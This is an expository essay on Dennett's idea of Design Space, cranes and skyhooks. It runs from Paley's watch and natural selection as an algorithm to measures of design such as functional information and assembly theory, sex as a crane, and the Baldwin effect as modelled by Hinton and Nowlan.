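# Dennett's Design Space, cranes and skyhooks, and their place in thinking about AI

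## How design can arise without a designer

In *Darwin's Dangerous Idea*, Daniel Dennett (1995) argued that every design, whether a wing, a watch or a mind, results from slow, laborious work that natural selection began. He called the range of possible designs Design Space, and he held that it contains both living things and artifacts. He called products of evolution that speed up this work "cranes". A "skyhook" would be a mind or power that produces designs without having come from such work itself, and Dennett thought there were none.

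Dennett, an American philosopher who died in April 2024, taught at Tufts University and wrote mostly about minds, free will and evolution. When he wrote the book, "artificial intelligence" mainly meant programs that people wrote by hand for a particular task, such as Roger Schank's, which were meant to follow ordinary conversation. It also covered some small neural networks. Language Log's *Artificial Intelligence and its evil twin, Darwinism* observed in 2025 that people now use the term for something rather different.

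### Paley's watch

The argument that Dennett set out to answer is older than Darwin. William Paley, in *On The Teleological Argument*, the opening chapters of his book *Natural Theology*, imagines finding a stone and a watch while walking across a heath. For all the walker knows, the stone might have lain there forever. But Paley argues that somebody must have made the watch, because it would not tell the time if its parts had a different shape, size or arrangement. Its spring drives a chain, the chain turns a train of wheels, the wheels move a pointer at an even pace, and the only glass part is where someone needs to see through. Paley thought an eye gives the same evidence of a maker as a telescope does. A fish's lens, for example, is rounder than a land animal's, as the bending of light in water requires.

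Paley also tried to answer a possible objection. If the watch contained lathes and files with which it built another watch, then it might itself have come from an earlier watch, and that one from an earlier one still, without end. Paley replied that going back doesn't make the design easier to explain, because every watch in the series needs explaining as much as the last. He compared the series to a hanging chain, which can't hold itself up even if it has infinitely many links. But he granted that if the difficulty shrank a little with each step back, going back far enough might exhaust it.

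Darwin's theory fits that exception very well. An eye's ancestors get cruder the further back they are traced, until there is hardly anything left that needs a designer to explain it. Paley's reply depends on his imaginary watches all having the same mechanism.

David Hume had criticised the argument a generation earlier in his *Dialogues Concerning Natural Religion* (1779), as Dennett recounts in his first chapter. Hume's sceptic, Philo, asks what explains the order in a designer's mind if order needs a mind to explain it. He also suggests that a stupid world-maker might have botched many worlds and improved his work over ages of trial and error. But Hume had no worked-out alternative to chance or a designer, and at the end Philo concedes that the first cause probably resembles a mind. Almost a century before Hume, John Locke thought he could prove this, on the grounds that unthinking matter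 could no more produce a thinking being than nothing could produce matter.

Dennett accepts Paley's premise that watches and eyes do not just happen. They are products of research and development (R and D), his term for design work, which takes time and energy. To show how much R and D a familiar animal embodies, he borrows an example from the psychologist Richard Gregory. No engineer could build a box that turns scrambled eggs into whole ones, but a live hen in a box can do this for a while if someone feeds her the scrambled eggs. But Dennett rejects Paley's further assumption that only a mind can do design work.

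### Selection as an algorithm

Darwin's alternative requires that organisms vary, that offspring tend to resemble their parents more than their parents' contemporaries, and that parents produce more young than can survive to breed. Darwin took the last point from Thomas Malthus's essay on population and applied it to elephants, the slowest breeders he knew. He calculated that a single pair would have fifteen million living descendants after five centuries. The figure was wrong and he later revised it, but the principle holds. Elephants have existed for millions of years without covering the Earth, so most lines of descent must fail. If some variants cope even slightly better than others, more of the next generation will descend from them and inherit whatever made the difference. The process then repeats, starting from the improved stock.

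In his second chapter, Dennett calls natural selection an algorithm, meaning a procedure that reliably yields a certain sort of result if nothing goes wrong with its steps. The material it runs on does not matter. Long division works in pencil or in skywriting, and Darwin could describe selection without knowing what a gene was. Each step is simple enough for a "dutiful idiot" or a plain machine to carry out without understanding.

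Dennett explains that last feature with tournaments. A knockout competition among 1,024 coin-tossers is certain to produce someone who has won ten tosses in a row. Nobody can predict who it will be, and the winner has no skill at tossing coins, so they are as likely as anyone to lose an eleventh toss. If the players switch to tennis, the late rounds fill up with people who would probably win again, although an injury can still eliminate the best of them. Natural selection is like the tennis tournament in that it tends to favour variants that work but doesn't guarantee their success. Even this tendency lasts only while conditions stay steady enough for the same abilities to remain useful. Natural selection did not have to produce human beings, just as the coin tournament did not have to produce the particular person who won it.

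Dennett admits, on page 59, that one could treat any process as an algorithm, and his examples include surf sorting the sand on a beach. Calling natural selection an algorithm therefore doesn't explain how eyes arose. The substantive claim is that this mindless procedure is powerful enough to have done all the design work visible in the living world in the time available.

Dennett regards Darwin's claim that species descend from earlier species as settled. He also thinks the case for natural selection as the main cause is very strong, but he allowed in 1995 that doubts about its reach were still intellectually respectable. Darwin himself called selection the main but not the only means of change, and he said his theory would fail if someone found a complex organ that could not have formed through many slight modifications. As *Natural Induction* puts it, Darwin showed that at least one natural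 process can produce adaptation without a designer, which leaves open whether others can too.

### The strange inversion

One early critic understood the implications of Darwin's theory better than many of its supporters did. In a passage that Dennett reprints on page 65 and dates to 1868, the critic complains that the theory makes "Absolute Ignorance" the artificer. He says that, according to Darwin, one can make a perfect and beautiful machine without knowing how to make it, and he calls this a "strange inversion of reasoning". Dennett cites him as MacKenzie, but he was probably Robert Mackenzie Beverley, since a library record lists Beverley's *The Darwinian theory of the transmutation of species* under the same London publisher, with the date 1867. Wikipedia's *Robert Mackenzie Beverley* describes a Yorkshire magistrate and controversialist who left the Quakers and joined the Plymouth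 Brethren.

Dennett thought the critic had summed up Darwin exactly, and adopted the insult as a slogan. On Darwin's account, clever things were being made long before there were creatures who understood what they were making, whereas people had always assumed that making something clever takes something cleverer. In *Darwin's "Strange Inversion of Reasoning"*, Dennett (2009) credited the mathematician Alan Turing with a second inversion, that a perfect computing machine need not know what arithmetic is.

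To show what the inversion overturned, Dennett sketches the older view of the world as a Cosmic Pyramid, with God at the top, followed by Mind, Design, Order, Chaos and, at the bottom, Nothing. The boundary between Order and Design matters most here. Order is mere regularity, like that of the planets' orbits, while Design is order that serves a purpose, as the parts of an eye serve seeing. Before Darwin the difference hardly mattered, because both were thought to come from God. As Dennett tells it, Darwin proposed that, given the purposeless regularity of physics and enough time, design would emerge.

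If mindless processes can produce design, it is hard to see why they couldn't also produce minds. Mind still ranks high in the pyramid, but as one of the most elaborate effects of these processes rather than their cause.

Some of Darwin's allies would not go that far. Alfred Russel Wallace, who had arrived at natural selection independently, later argued that it did not account for human consciousness. The American naturalist Asa Gray proposed that God had intended the variations and foreseen how the laws of nature would select among them. Gray's version is hard to refute, because a biologist would expect to see much the same thing whether or not it were true. But it gives up the need for a separate act of design behind each wing and each eye, and that need was most of Paley's evidence.

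The physicist Paul Davies objected in 1992 that the human mind cannot be a minor by-product of mindless forces. Dennett answers on page 66 that Davies is relying on the prejudice that anything important must come from something more important. This answer seems right, but it shows only that a lowly origin would not make minds trivial. Showing that minds had a lowly origin requires the evidence for evolution and whatever can be shown about brains.

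Many readers took Darwin to have made all talk of purposes in nature obsolete, but *Teleonomy*, a paper on the proposed replacement for such talk, argues that he left the matter complicated and ambiguous, and that scholars still dispute what he believed about it. Dennett holds that eyes really are for seeing, and denies only that somebody had to intend them to be.

Dennett also reinterprets the height of the pyramid as a measure of how much design a thing contains, meaning how much R and D it took to produce. On this scale artifacts can outrank animals. Finding a clam-rake on an alien beach would be more exciting than finding a clam, because a planet has to produce a clam-rake-maker before it can produce a clam-rake. Dennett concedes on page 71 that nobody has a general way to measure design, and he relies on the intuition that a car contains more of it than a bicycle, and a shark more than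 an amoeba. The scale is therefore too imprecise to support an argument that needs exact heights.

### Saved work

Dennett explains how blind steps could add up to a shark in the third section of his third chapter. Under what he calls the Principle of the Accumulation of Design, a process that conserves the design work done at each stage never has to repeat that work.

Coin tosses illustrate how much this saves. Suppose the goal is ten heads in a row, and any tail means starting again. On average that takes 2,046 tosses. If the tosser can instead keep each head and toss again only the coins that came up tails, the average falls to 20. For a hundred heads the figures are about 2.5 × 10^30 and 200. In living things, inheritance preserves earlier gains. The comparison makes natural selection look more powerful than it is in one respect, because it counts every head as worth keeping, whereas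 selection favours a half-built organ only if it already does some good. This is why Darwin's critics have so often looked for organs whose early stages seem useless.

The principle also helps biologists interpret resemblances. Designing something new takes far more work than copying, so when two elaborate things match, the simplest explanation is that one came from the other or that both came from a common source. Courts reason the same way. If a paragraph in a new book is nearly identical to one in an older book, a sensible jury won't demand to know exactly how the author got the text, unless the paragraph is so formulaic that anybody might have written it. A firm whose product has the same insides as a rival's needs old blueprints and failed prototypes to show that it did its own design work. Similarly, a biologist who finds an unknown bird on a remote island will assume from the start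 that it is related to all other birds.

The assumption can be wrong. Eyes evolved independently dozens of times, by Dennett's count, and it is logically possible for the design on Earth to have more than one origin. But the principle puts the burden of proof on whoever claims an independent invention, and that burden grows with the amount of arbitrary detail the two designs share.

In his fifth chapter, Dennett adapts a Jorge Luis Borges story about a library of every possible book to picture the space in which this copying and altering takes place. His Library of Mendel holds every possible genome, written in the four letters of DNA. Each point in this space is one complete sequence, and the smallest step is a change of one letter. A human genome has about 3 billion letters, so about 9 billion other sequences are a single substitution away. The number of possible sequences of that length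 has about 1.8 billion digits. Nearly all of these sequences are gibberish and would build nothing alive in any cell. A lineage can sample only a tiny fraction of the library, and it has to start from the sequences its living members already carry. Dennett therefore counts a form of life as biologically possible only relative to a starting point and a way of moving through the space.

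## Dennett's claim that organisms and artifacts share one Design Space

A lineage will travel a long way through the Library of Mendel even without selection. Biologists call this random genetic drift. The random changes almost never cancel out, because each generation undergoes only a few of the enormous number of changes open to it. Dennett describes this motion as sideways (chapter 6, p. 125). The genomes become less like those of their ancestors, but the organisms get no better at anything.

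Without selection, designs would get worse as they were copied, because most copying errors make no difference and most of the others do harm. Dennett compares copying errors to misprints in *Moby-Dick*. Readers would overlook nearly all of them, a few would spoil a sentence, and it is very hard to find a single letter whose replacement would improve the book. Selection removes the harmful errors and keeps the rare helpful ones. Dennett calls the resulting improvement "lifting", and he counts only lifting as R and D.

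The distinction between distance and design clarifies an old doubt about whether natural selection had enough time. Genomes had more than enough time to drift as far apart as they have. The mutation rate limits how fast they can drift, and actual evolution is much slower than that because selection removes so many of the changes. Anyone who doubts that there was enough time must therefore be thinking of design. Dennett points out on page 126 that this doubt makes little sense coming from someone who also thinks design can't be measured even roughly. But Dennett also needs some measure of design to show that four billion years was long enough.

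Dennett thinks that measuring design requires looking at the whole organism and what it does in its surroundings. Genomes alone aren't enough, just as a critic couldn't tell a great novel from a good one by counting letters. Complexity isn't the right measure either. Dennett admires the British Seagull, an outboard motor with very few parts that can break, but he doesn't think anyone admires a paddle as much, though it is even simpler. On page 133 he describes lifting as the discovery of good ways to solve problems. Every organism faces some of these problems from the start. Others come from rival species, or from whatever solution the organism's own ancestors happened to adopt.

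### Forced moves and historical accidents

In chess, a forced move is the only one that avoids disaster. The rules allow other moves, but any player who wants to stay in the game will see which one to make. Dennett thinks that living things face forced moves too. Large molecules tend to break down, so an organism that can't take in fresh material and energy won't last long. He therefore expects life on any planet to have a metabolism. He also expects it to have a boundary, since a thing that preserves itself lacks the resources to preserve the whole world as well.

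Eyes are not quite a forced move, because plants do well without them. But for a creature that moves around in clear air or water with plenty of daylight, vision is an efficient and accurate way to learn about distant things. Dennett would bet that such creatures on other planets have eyes, and the repeated evolution of eyes on Earth supports that bet. Whether a move is necessary always depends on the creature's goal and circumstances. The more common the circumstances, the more often the same solution should turn up.

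Some circumstances are purely local. The top row of letters on an English keyboard begins with QWERTY because early typewriters jammed when typists hit neighbouring keys in quick succession, and this layout kept common pairs apart. By the time jamming was no longer a problem, millions of people had learned the layout and changing it would have been too difficult. Dennett takes the example from the computer scientist Seymour Papert, and on page 122 he suggests that something similar may explain why no birds have horns. A law of biology may rule them out, or birds may just have no easy route to horns from where they started. Because we can study life on only one planet, it is hard to tell biological laws from historical accidents that persisted.

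Dennett applies these ideas to an imaginary message from intelligent aliens. He would expect their arithmetic to match ours, because arithmetic is right and variations on it are not. He supports this with an argument from Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence. Minsky considered the set of all possible computing processes, nearly all of which do hardly anything. Useful ones are so rare among the simplest processes that any two with similar results probably have identical results. He called this the Sparseness Principle. It implies that no simple process is almost the same as arithmetic, so anyone who searches through simple processes will soon find arithmetic itself.

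Minsky stated his principle only for relatively simple processes, and it is much weaker for more complex ones. Two large programs, such as two word processors, can do the same job in very different ways. So the principle supports Dennett's expectation about numbers but gives no reason to expect the aliens' software to look like ours.

Dennett would be astonished, though, if the aliens wrote their numbers with our numerals. The symbol "§" would do just as well as "5" for the number after four, as would countless other shapes. Counting in tens would be a less surprising match. Humans probably do it because they have ten fingers, and the Maya counted in twenties. If the aliens also counted in tens, they might also have five digits on each hand, and there might even be some unknown advantage in having five. Binary computers would not be a surprising match, because there are good engineering reasons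 to use binary. The general rule, on page 132, is that two independent choices from a huge range of options will almost never match unless there is a reason for it.

### Telling copying from convergence

One such reason is copying, which Dennett's third chapter had already made the default explanation when two elaborate designs match. The sixth chapter adds an account of which resemblances count as evidence. Odd features and mistakes are much stronger evidence of where a design came from than features anyone would have hit upon, which provide little.

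The small bones in a mammal's ear, for example, correspond to bones in a reptile's jaw. Hearing does not require ear bones to come from a jaw, so the biologist Mark Ridley treats the match as evidence that mammals and reptiles share ancestors. Fossils of intermediate animals show the change under way. Streamlining would be much weaker evidence of shared ancestry, because any animal that swims fast needs it.

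Scholars of ancient texts were using the same method by Darwin's time. Plato's own manuscripts are lost, and the surviving texts are copies of copies. Copies that share the same mistakes probably descend from the one in which a scribe first made them. Scholars could infer from one group of errors that a scribe taking dictation had pronounced Greek differently from the person reading aloud. The method isn't infallible, though. Nineteenth-century scholars assumed that all the surviving manuscripts descended from the three oldest, which later researchers using computers found much too simple.

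In Dennett's best example, a colleague sent Otto Neugebauer, an 89-year-old historian of astronomy, a photograph in 1988 of a scrap of Greek papyrus with a column of numbers on it. From the differences between successive numbers, Neugebauer worked out that they came from one particular column of a Babylonian table of the moon's positions. An independent Greek astronomer would have got similar numbers, because the moon's motion constrains any such table. But there are many ways to do the calculation, so only someone who was copying would have got exactly the same numbers. Publishers of reference books use the same fact to catch copying. Dennett had heard that *Who's Who* included a few invented people so that it could detect a rival who copied its entries.

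Ordinary people seem to reason this way too. *Detecting social transmission in the design of artifacts via inverse planning* describes an experiment in which participants judged whether either of two characters, who had each built a tool to solve a puzzle box, had copied the other. A model that accounted for which materials each character had, and which materials would work, predicted these judgments from trial to trial, while simpler models that ignored these constraints did not. The participants were making roughly the allowances Dennett recommends, since a matching tool is weak evidence of copying if there was only one sensible way to make it.

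Dennett uses the same idea to explain why discovery feels different from creation. The psychologist Nicholas Humphrey asked which of four masterpieces we should give up if we had to lose one: Newton's *Principia*, Chaucer's *Canterbury Tales*, Mozart's *Don Giovanni* or the Eiffel Tower. He chose the *Principia*, because somebody else would have produced its results within a few years. Many routes through Design Space lead to Newton's results, whereas the *Canterbury Tales* depended on Chaucer's own route. Dennett adds that scientists would still hate to lose Newton's actual work, because they can use his methods on other problems.

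### The case for a single space

Dennett mixes organisms with artifacts for most of the chapter, and on page 135 he says he did so deliberately. He then states his "Central Salvo", that there is only one Design Space and that everything actual in it is connected.

This contradicts Aristotle's division between natural and crafted things. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, he held that natural things have their origin in themselves, whereas a crafted thing originates in the form its maker has in mind. Many philosophers still define an artifact as something made intentionally for a purpose. Dennett can accept this definition, but he denies that the explanation of an artifact can stop at the maker's mind, because the maker also needs explaining.

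Dennett's main argument is that human designers evolved, so whatever they make has evolution in its history. The clam-rake on the alien beach, for example, could not exist without an evolved maker. Dennett also borrows the biologist Richard Dawkins's idea of the extended phenotype, which covers the effects genes have outside the body. A biologist can't judge whether a spider's genome is viable without considering the web, or a beaver's without considering the dam. Dennett says the same of human genomes and culture, including books.

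This argument establishes a common ancestry, but ancestry alone doesn't make something a design. Traffic jams and litter also come from evolved creatures, though nobody worked on them to solve a problem. A shared Design Space is interesting only if the same kind of work goes on in both domains, so the parallels between them matter a great deal to Dennett's case. Engineering and evolution both involve forced moves, both preserve old accidents, and both leave the same sort of evidence of copying.

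Artifacts also have family trees. Dennett traces part of his book's ancestry on page 143. Douglas Hofstadter encouraged him to read Dawkins's *The Selfish Gene* in 1980, and the two were exchanging recommendations only because Hofstadter had earlier reviewed one of Dennett's books. Without those accidents, Dennett would probably have written a different book or none. The family trees of artifacts and organisms sometimes join. In 2009 Dennett gave the example of tobacco plants that glow because they carry firefly genes. These plants belong to the tree of life as much as spider webs do, but they could not have arisen without human culture.

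Another of Dennett's arguments, about libraries, is weaker. Borges's library of all possible books includes every genome, printed in the letters A, C, G and T. Dennett says that much of Borges's library is also "contained" in the Library of Mendel, because the Library of Mendel holds authors' genomes. Borges's library literally contains the genomes, but no genome spells out a novel, so Dennett's claim about the Library of Mendel means only that authors are organisms.

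Dennett concedes that the human part of Design Space differs from the rest in important ways. Human designers have foresight, can concentrate their intelligence on one problem, and can state their reasons, whereas natural selection works without foresight and its work is spread over vast stretches of time. Dennett compares the food sieve of a caddis-fly larva with a lobster trap, which has similar features for similar reasons. People have understood the reasons for the trap and explained them in a patent application, but neither the larva nor natural selection represents the reasons for the sieve anywhere. He allows that trap-makers may have found some features by centuries of blind trial and error, so the two cases are not perfectly distinct.

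Designs also pass more freely between people than between species. An inventor can take an idea from a stranger on another continent, whereas animals get nearly all their genes from their parents. Dennett mentions one exception, in which a mite seems to have carried DNA from one species of fruit fly to another. Bacteria swap genes routinely, so the contrast holds mainly for animals and plants.

These differences make it harder to assume that "design" refers to the same quantity everywhere in Design Space. Dennett treats it as a quantity when he says that some things contain more of it than others. His claim that a line of descent runs from bacteria to books is unaffected.

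### How much design does a thing contain?

Dennett says on page 134 that Design Space has no single summit, and no ladder with marked steps for comparing distant branches of life. A creature without eyes is not worse than one with eyes, because its ancestors may never have faced the problem that eyes solve. Even the same problem can take different amounts of work to solve.

He illustrates this with a story about a puzzle put to the mathematician John von Neumann. Two trains start 100 miles apart and approach each other at 30 and 20 miles an hour, while a bird flies back and forth between them at 120. How far does the bird fly before they meet? You can add up the bird's trips one by one, but it is easier to notice that the trains meet after two hours, so the bird flies 240 miles. Von Neumann added up the trips almost instantly, and was embarrassed to learn that there was an easier way. The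 extra work didn't make his answer any better. Similarly, two eyes that see equally well may have taken very different amounts of R and D.

Dennett therefore needs a measure of the design work behind a thing that applies to both sharks and cars. Researchers have since proposed several measures that seem suitable.

The most promising is functional information, which the biologist Jack Szostak introduced in 2003 for molecules such as RNA, a chemical relative of DNA. Hazen, Griffin and colleagues (2007), in *Functional Information and the Emergence of Biocomplexity*, applied it more widely. The calculation begins with a job and a minimum standard of performance. If F is the fraction of all possible configurations that meet the standard, then the functional information in bits is

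I = −log₂ F

If every configuration meets the standard, the result is zero bits. If only one in a million does, the result is about 20 bits, because halving a million twenty times leaves roughly one. For a system with N configurations, the maximum is log₂ N bits, when only one configuration meets the standard.

One of Hazen and colleagues' examples is a ten-letter message that would bring the fire brigade to a house at the corner of Main Street and Maple Street. They guess that around 1,000 of the roughly 1.4 × 10^14 ten-letter strings would work, including FIREONMAIN and a few misspellings. That gives about 37 bits. If vaguer, less effective messages such as FIREHELPME also counted, more strings would qualify and the figure would fall.

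They also generated ten million random programs in Avida, a simulated world of self-copying computer programs. About one program in a thousand could perform at least one logical or arithmetic operation, so that ability corresponds to roughly 10 bits of functional information. When they raised the standard, the functional information sometimes jumped instead of climbing smoothly. In programs of 300 instructions, it always jumped between 48 and 49 repetitions of one logical operation. They attribute the jumps to unrelated families of programs, each with its own maximum performance, and a whole family dropping out when the standard exceeds its maximum. RNA molecules that bind to a small molecule called GTP fall into at least 11 distinct classes. Binding ten times more strongly requires about 10 more bits, so molecules that can do it are about a thousand times rarer.

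These results are useful to Dennett because they show that in simple cases one can estimate how rare good designs are, and that quite different designs can do the same job. The method also works the same whether a person or natural selection produced the design. Wong, Cleland and colleagues (2023), in *On the roles of function and selection in evolving systems*, apply the method to languages, computer code and scientific knowledge as well as to living things. They propose a law that functional information increases whenever many configurations of a system undergo selection for some function. Quanta Magazine's *Why Everything in the Universe Turns More Complex* (2025) brought the idea to a wide audience. Robert Hazen and Michael Wong, who helped propose the law, also wrote a book about it, *Time's Second Arrow*, which they discussed in PBS's *Bob and Mike’s Big Idea with Bob Hazen and Mike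 Wong*.

But functional information measures how unlikely it is that a single random throw would produce something that works, which was Paley's puzzle. It doesn't measure R and D, because it doesn't show how much work a process that saves its gains would need to do. In the coin tosses from Dennett's principle of accumulation, a hundred heads represents 100 bits whether the tosser starts again after every tail or keeps each head, but starting again takes about 10^28 times as many tosses.

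The score also depends on which function one chooses. Wong and colleagues count stability as a function, which allows them to include stars and minerals. Dennett would call a crystal's regularity Order rather than Design, because the crystal isn't for anything. With a free choice of function, almost any object could get a high score. A pebble that fits exactly into a particular hole in a particular rock would score high because very few possible pebbles would fit, even though no engineering went into it. Somebody has to decide what a thing is for before calculating its score, so the formula can't settle where design begins.

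A thing's functional information can change even when the thing itself does not. *Emergence of functional information from multivariate correlations* (2021) cites research on an enzyme that HIV needs, whose functional information falls when patients start taking antiviral drugs and rises again as the virus evolves resistance. This is reasonable if the aim is to measure how well the enzyme works in its current environment, and Dennett agrees that one must judge organisms in their environments. But the drugs don't change how much R and D went into the enzyme.

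Nobody can do the calculation for most things that interest Dennett, because it requires knowing how well every possible configuration would perform. Wong and colleagues say that this is not feasible for most complex evolving systems. *Metabolism, information, and viability in a simulated physically-plausible protocell* (2024) had to use a sample of 160 strands even for a simulated protocell, a very simple model of an early cell, and a shark is far more complicated. For a car, it isn't even clear what to count, since the possible configurations might be arrangements of its parts or of its atoms, and the two would give very different answers. Some biologists go further and deny that anyone could list the possibilities for living things in advance.

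Measuring structure doesn't require choosing a function, but it makes it hard to tell a working design from a useless one. *From Molecules to Life* proposes a scale of molecular complexity and acknowledges that polyglycine, a chain that repeats a single amino acid, can score as high on it as a working enzyme.

Assembly theory, which the chemist Lee Cronin and the physicist Sara Walker developed with colleagues, handles that case better. An object's assembly index is the smallest number of joining steps needed to build it from basic parts, if anything already built can be reused. Spelling ABRACADABRA from single letters takes seven steps because the first ABRA can be reused, whereas adding one letter at a time would take ten. A repetitive chain therefore has a low index for its length. The theory also takes into account how many copies of the object exist, because one complicated molecule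 might be a fluke, but many identical ones suggest that something is producing them.

Critics doubt that the index is new. *Assembly Theory is an approximation to algorithmic complexity based on LZ compression* (2024) argues that it works in the same way as a family of file-compression methods that store repeated blocks only once. *Assembly Theory Reduced to Shannon Entropy and Rendered Redundant* (2024) offers a proof that the index is equivalent to an estimate of Shannon entropy, a measure of how unpredictable a string of symbols is. It also reports that ordinary compression does as well or better on the same data. Assembly theory's proponents reject the comparison with compression.

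Dennett's problem remains whoever is right about that. The index counts steps along the shortest possible route, which evolution seldom takes. It also doesn't measure whether the result is any good. A page of random letters has a high index, and a thousand photocopies of it would look like strong evidence of selection. In one way they would be, since photocopiers don't exist without a lot of R and D, but that R and D went into designing the photocopier, not the gibberish on the page.

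None of these is the measure of design that Dennett needs, so his claim that a car contains more design than a bicycle still rests on intuition. The intuition is probably right in easy cases like this one, where the car includes most of the bicycle's tricks and many others, but it is much less help in comparing a car with a shark.

Dennett's reasoning about copying does not need such a scale. It depends on how many equally good options were available. If 1,000 fire messages would work and two callers chose among them at random, they would pick the same one only once in a thousand times. A forced move leaves only one option, so a match is no evidence of copying, even though functional information is at its maximum. Almost any shape can serve as a numeral, so the functional information of a "5" is close to zero, but finding one in an alien message would be nearly conclusive evidence of copying.

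## Cranes and skyhooks, and how a crane works

Nobody can measure design well enough to check whether evolution had time to produce it all, so it helps to ask how fast evolution can work. Dennett thinks natural selection alone is slow but has produced several things that speed it up. In the fourth section of his third chapter, he calls them cranes, after the building equipment.

The word "skyhook" began as a pilots' joke. In the Oxford English Dictionary's earliest example, from 1915, a pilot ordered to stay in the air for another hour replies that his machine has no skyhooks. A hook hung from the sky would be useful for lifting things, but there is nothing to hang it from. A crane lifts things just as well, but somebody has to build it from available parts and stand it on solid ground.

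Dennett defines both terms on page 76. A skyhook is a "'mind-first' force or power or process", which would break the rule that every design, real or apparent, ultimately comes from "mindless, motiveless mechanicity". A crane is a subprocess or special feature of a design process that demonstrably speeds up natural selection locally. It must also demonstrably be a product of natural selection itself, one that biologists could have predicted or can at least explain afterwards.

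Dennett requires a crane both to speed up natural selection and to be a product of it. Without the first requirement, every wing and kidney would count as a crane, and without the second, so would a god who occasionally nudged a mutation in the right direction.

In essays he collected in 1991, Richard Rorty had already used "skyhook" in a different sense, for anything that would lift people out of their own beliefs so that they could compare those beliefs with reality itself. He also thought there was no such thing. But his skyhook concerns how beliefs are justified and Dennett's concerns where designs come from, so one could reject either and accept the other.

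Dennett uses the terms "crane" and "skyhook" to explain which kind of reductionism he accepts. He thinks the usual accusation of "reductionism" is too vague to answer, because the word can cover anything from the harmless claim that Supreme Court justices obey the law of gravity to the absurd idea that critics should compare Keats and Shelley molecule by molecule. On page 82, he distinguishes good reductionists, who think they can explain everything without skyhooks, from greedy reductionists, who think they can explain everything without cranes. Explaining a proverb directly by the selection of genes, without mentioning learning or language, would be greedy in this sense. The mistake is skipping steps that really happened, so it isn't greedy to leave out a crane that played no part.

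Dennett gives three examples of cranes: genetic engineering, sex and the Baldwin effect. Genetic engineering is the simplest, because people invented it to make new designs quickly. It can produce organisms, such as glowing tobacco plants, that ordinary evolution would never have reached. It also passes the test of origin, and so is a crane, if the engineers are wholly products of evolution. It would involve a skyhook if their minds could do something that no mindless process could have given them.

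### Sex

Sex seems an inefficient way to reproduce. An asexual parent passes on all of its genes, whereas a sexual parent passes on only half and also has to find a mate. Dennett says biologists generally agree that sexual species nevertheless move through Design Space much faster. He adds that this can't be why sex evolved, because natural selection has no foresight, so a habit that puts parents at a disadvantage won't spread just because it helps their distant descendants. Sex must have had some more immediate benefit, and in 1995 biologists had several competing ideas about what it was.

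It is easier to see why sex would speed up evolution. If two helpful mutations arise in different members of an asexual population, their lines of descent compete, and when one line wins, the other's mutation is lost. Sex can combine both mutations in one descendant. It can also separate a helpful mutation from a harmful one in the same genome.

McDonald, Rice and Desai tested this with yeast in an experiment published in *Nature* in 2016. They kept six sexual and twelve asexual populations going for about 1,000 generations. The sexual populations mated once every 90 generations, and the team otherwise kept conditions as similar as it could for both groups. The sexual populations became significantly fitter than the asexual ones.

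The team also sequenced four populations of each kind every 90 generations to see how this happened. In the asexual populations, groups of unrelated mutations rose and fell in frequency together because the same cells carried them. Some harmful mutations spread through an entire population because they were in the same cells as helpful ones. In the sexual populations, most mutations rose and fell independently. Fewer of them spread through an entire population, and the team found only one of these that looked harmful. That mutation was harmful in the ancestral yeast but helpful in an evolved strain.

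This is good evidence that sex speeds up adaptation, and it shows how. It doesn't explain why sex evolved, since the experimenters decided when the yeast would mate. Dennett called sex a crane because there were several plausible explanations of its origin and none of them needed a miracle. That is reasonable, but it falls short of the demonstration his definition requires.

Sex doesn't help everywhere, either. In *Experimental tests on the evolution of sex and recombination*, Parée and Teotónio review many such experiments and find that sexual populations generally adapt faster, especially to harsh new environments. The results are mixed in mild environments, where one study found more adaptation with sex, another found no difference, and a third found that sex made populations less fit. Sex can break up good combinations of genes as well as create them, and a population that is already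 well adapted has more to lose. The benefits may also change over time. In *Sex initiates adaptive evolution by recombination between beneficial loci*, sex helped animals living on algae in salty water with little food at the very start of adaptation, by combining good versions of different genes. The paper suggests that clearing out harmful mutations might matter more later.

### Learning and the Baldwin effect

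Dennett's remaining example is the Baldwin effect, named after the psychologist James Mark Baldwin, who described it in 1896. Conwy Lloyd Morgan and H. F. Osborn had the same idea at about the same time. Baldwin accepted Darwin's theory but disliked how small a role minds had in it. He wondered whether an animal that solved a problem during its life could make the problem easier for its descendants.

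The philosopher David Papineau says a Baldwin effect occurs when a period in which organisms learn a trait leads to the trait becoming innate throughout the population. The population would seem to be inheriting learned habits, an idea usually associated with the French naturalist Lamarck, but no individual would inherit what its parents had learned. August Weismann had persuaded Baldwin and others that changes elsewhere in the body do not reach the eggs and sperm, and *Beyond the Baldwin Effect* explains that Baldwin's mechanism is consistent with this.

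Dennett uses an imaginary species whose members have differently wired brains to explain how this could happen (pp. 77–79). Only one wiring provides a "Good Trick", a talent that greatly improves an animal's chances. All the other wirings are about equally useless, however similar they are to it. If height represents fitness, the right wiring sticks up like a telephone pole in a desert, with no slope for natural selection to climb.

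Now suppose the animals can rewire themselves by trial and error, and will keep the Good Trick if they find it. Those that start with nearly the right wiring are more likely to find it, and to find it early, so they leave more offspring. Fitness now rises as the starting wiring gets closer to the Good Trick, which turns the pole into the top of a hill.

Hinton and Nowlan (1987), in *How Learning Can Guide Evolution*, turned the idea into a computer simulation. Each of the 1,000 organisms has 20 possible brain connections and a gene for each. A gene can set its connection correctly, set it incorrectly, or leave it to learning. At the start, about a quarter of the genes are right, a quarter are wrong and half are learnable. Each organism gets up to 1,000 guesses, and each guess sets all its learnable connections at random. Only one of the 2^20 (about a million) combinations is useful, and getting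 19 connections right is no better than getting none right.

Consider an organism with ten right genes and ten learnable ones. There are 2^10 = 1,024 ways to set the learnable connections, so the chance of finding the right combination in 1,000 guesses is

1 − (1 − 1/1,024)^1,000 ≈ 0.62

or 62%. With 15 learnable genes the chance falls to about 3%. With only five, success is practically certain and takes 32 guesses on average. But an organism with even one wrong gene can never succeed, and most of the organisms start with several. Only about three in the first thousand have none.

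Organisms that succeed early leave more offspring. An organism's chance of becoming a parent is proportional to

1 + 19 × (unused guesses ÷ 1,000)

An organism that starts life with all 20 genes right is therefore 20 times as likely to be chosen as a parent as one that never succeeds, and one that succeeds halfway through its guesses is 10.5 times as likely. The offspring take some genes from each parent but inherit nothing that either parent learned.

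Wrong genes disappear from the population within about 20 generations. According to Houghton (2024) in *Cooperation as well as learning*, the population then stays at about 55% right genes and 45% learnable ones. *How to Shift Bias* puts average fitness after 50 generations at about 11.6, compared with about 1 for a population that can't learn.

Hinton and Nowlan concluded that a single guess can help the evolutionary search almost as much as producing and testing a whole new organism. A guess also takes much less time and energy. Learning works as a crane here because much of the search happens through guesses instead of births and deaths.

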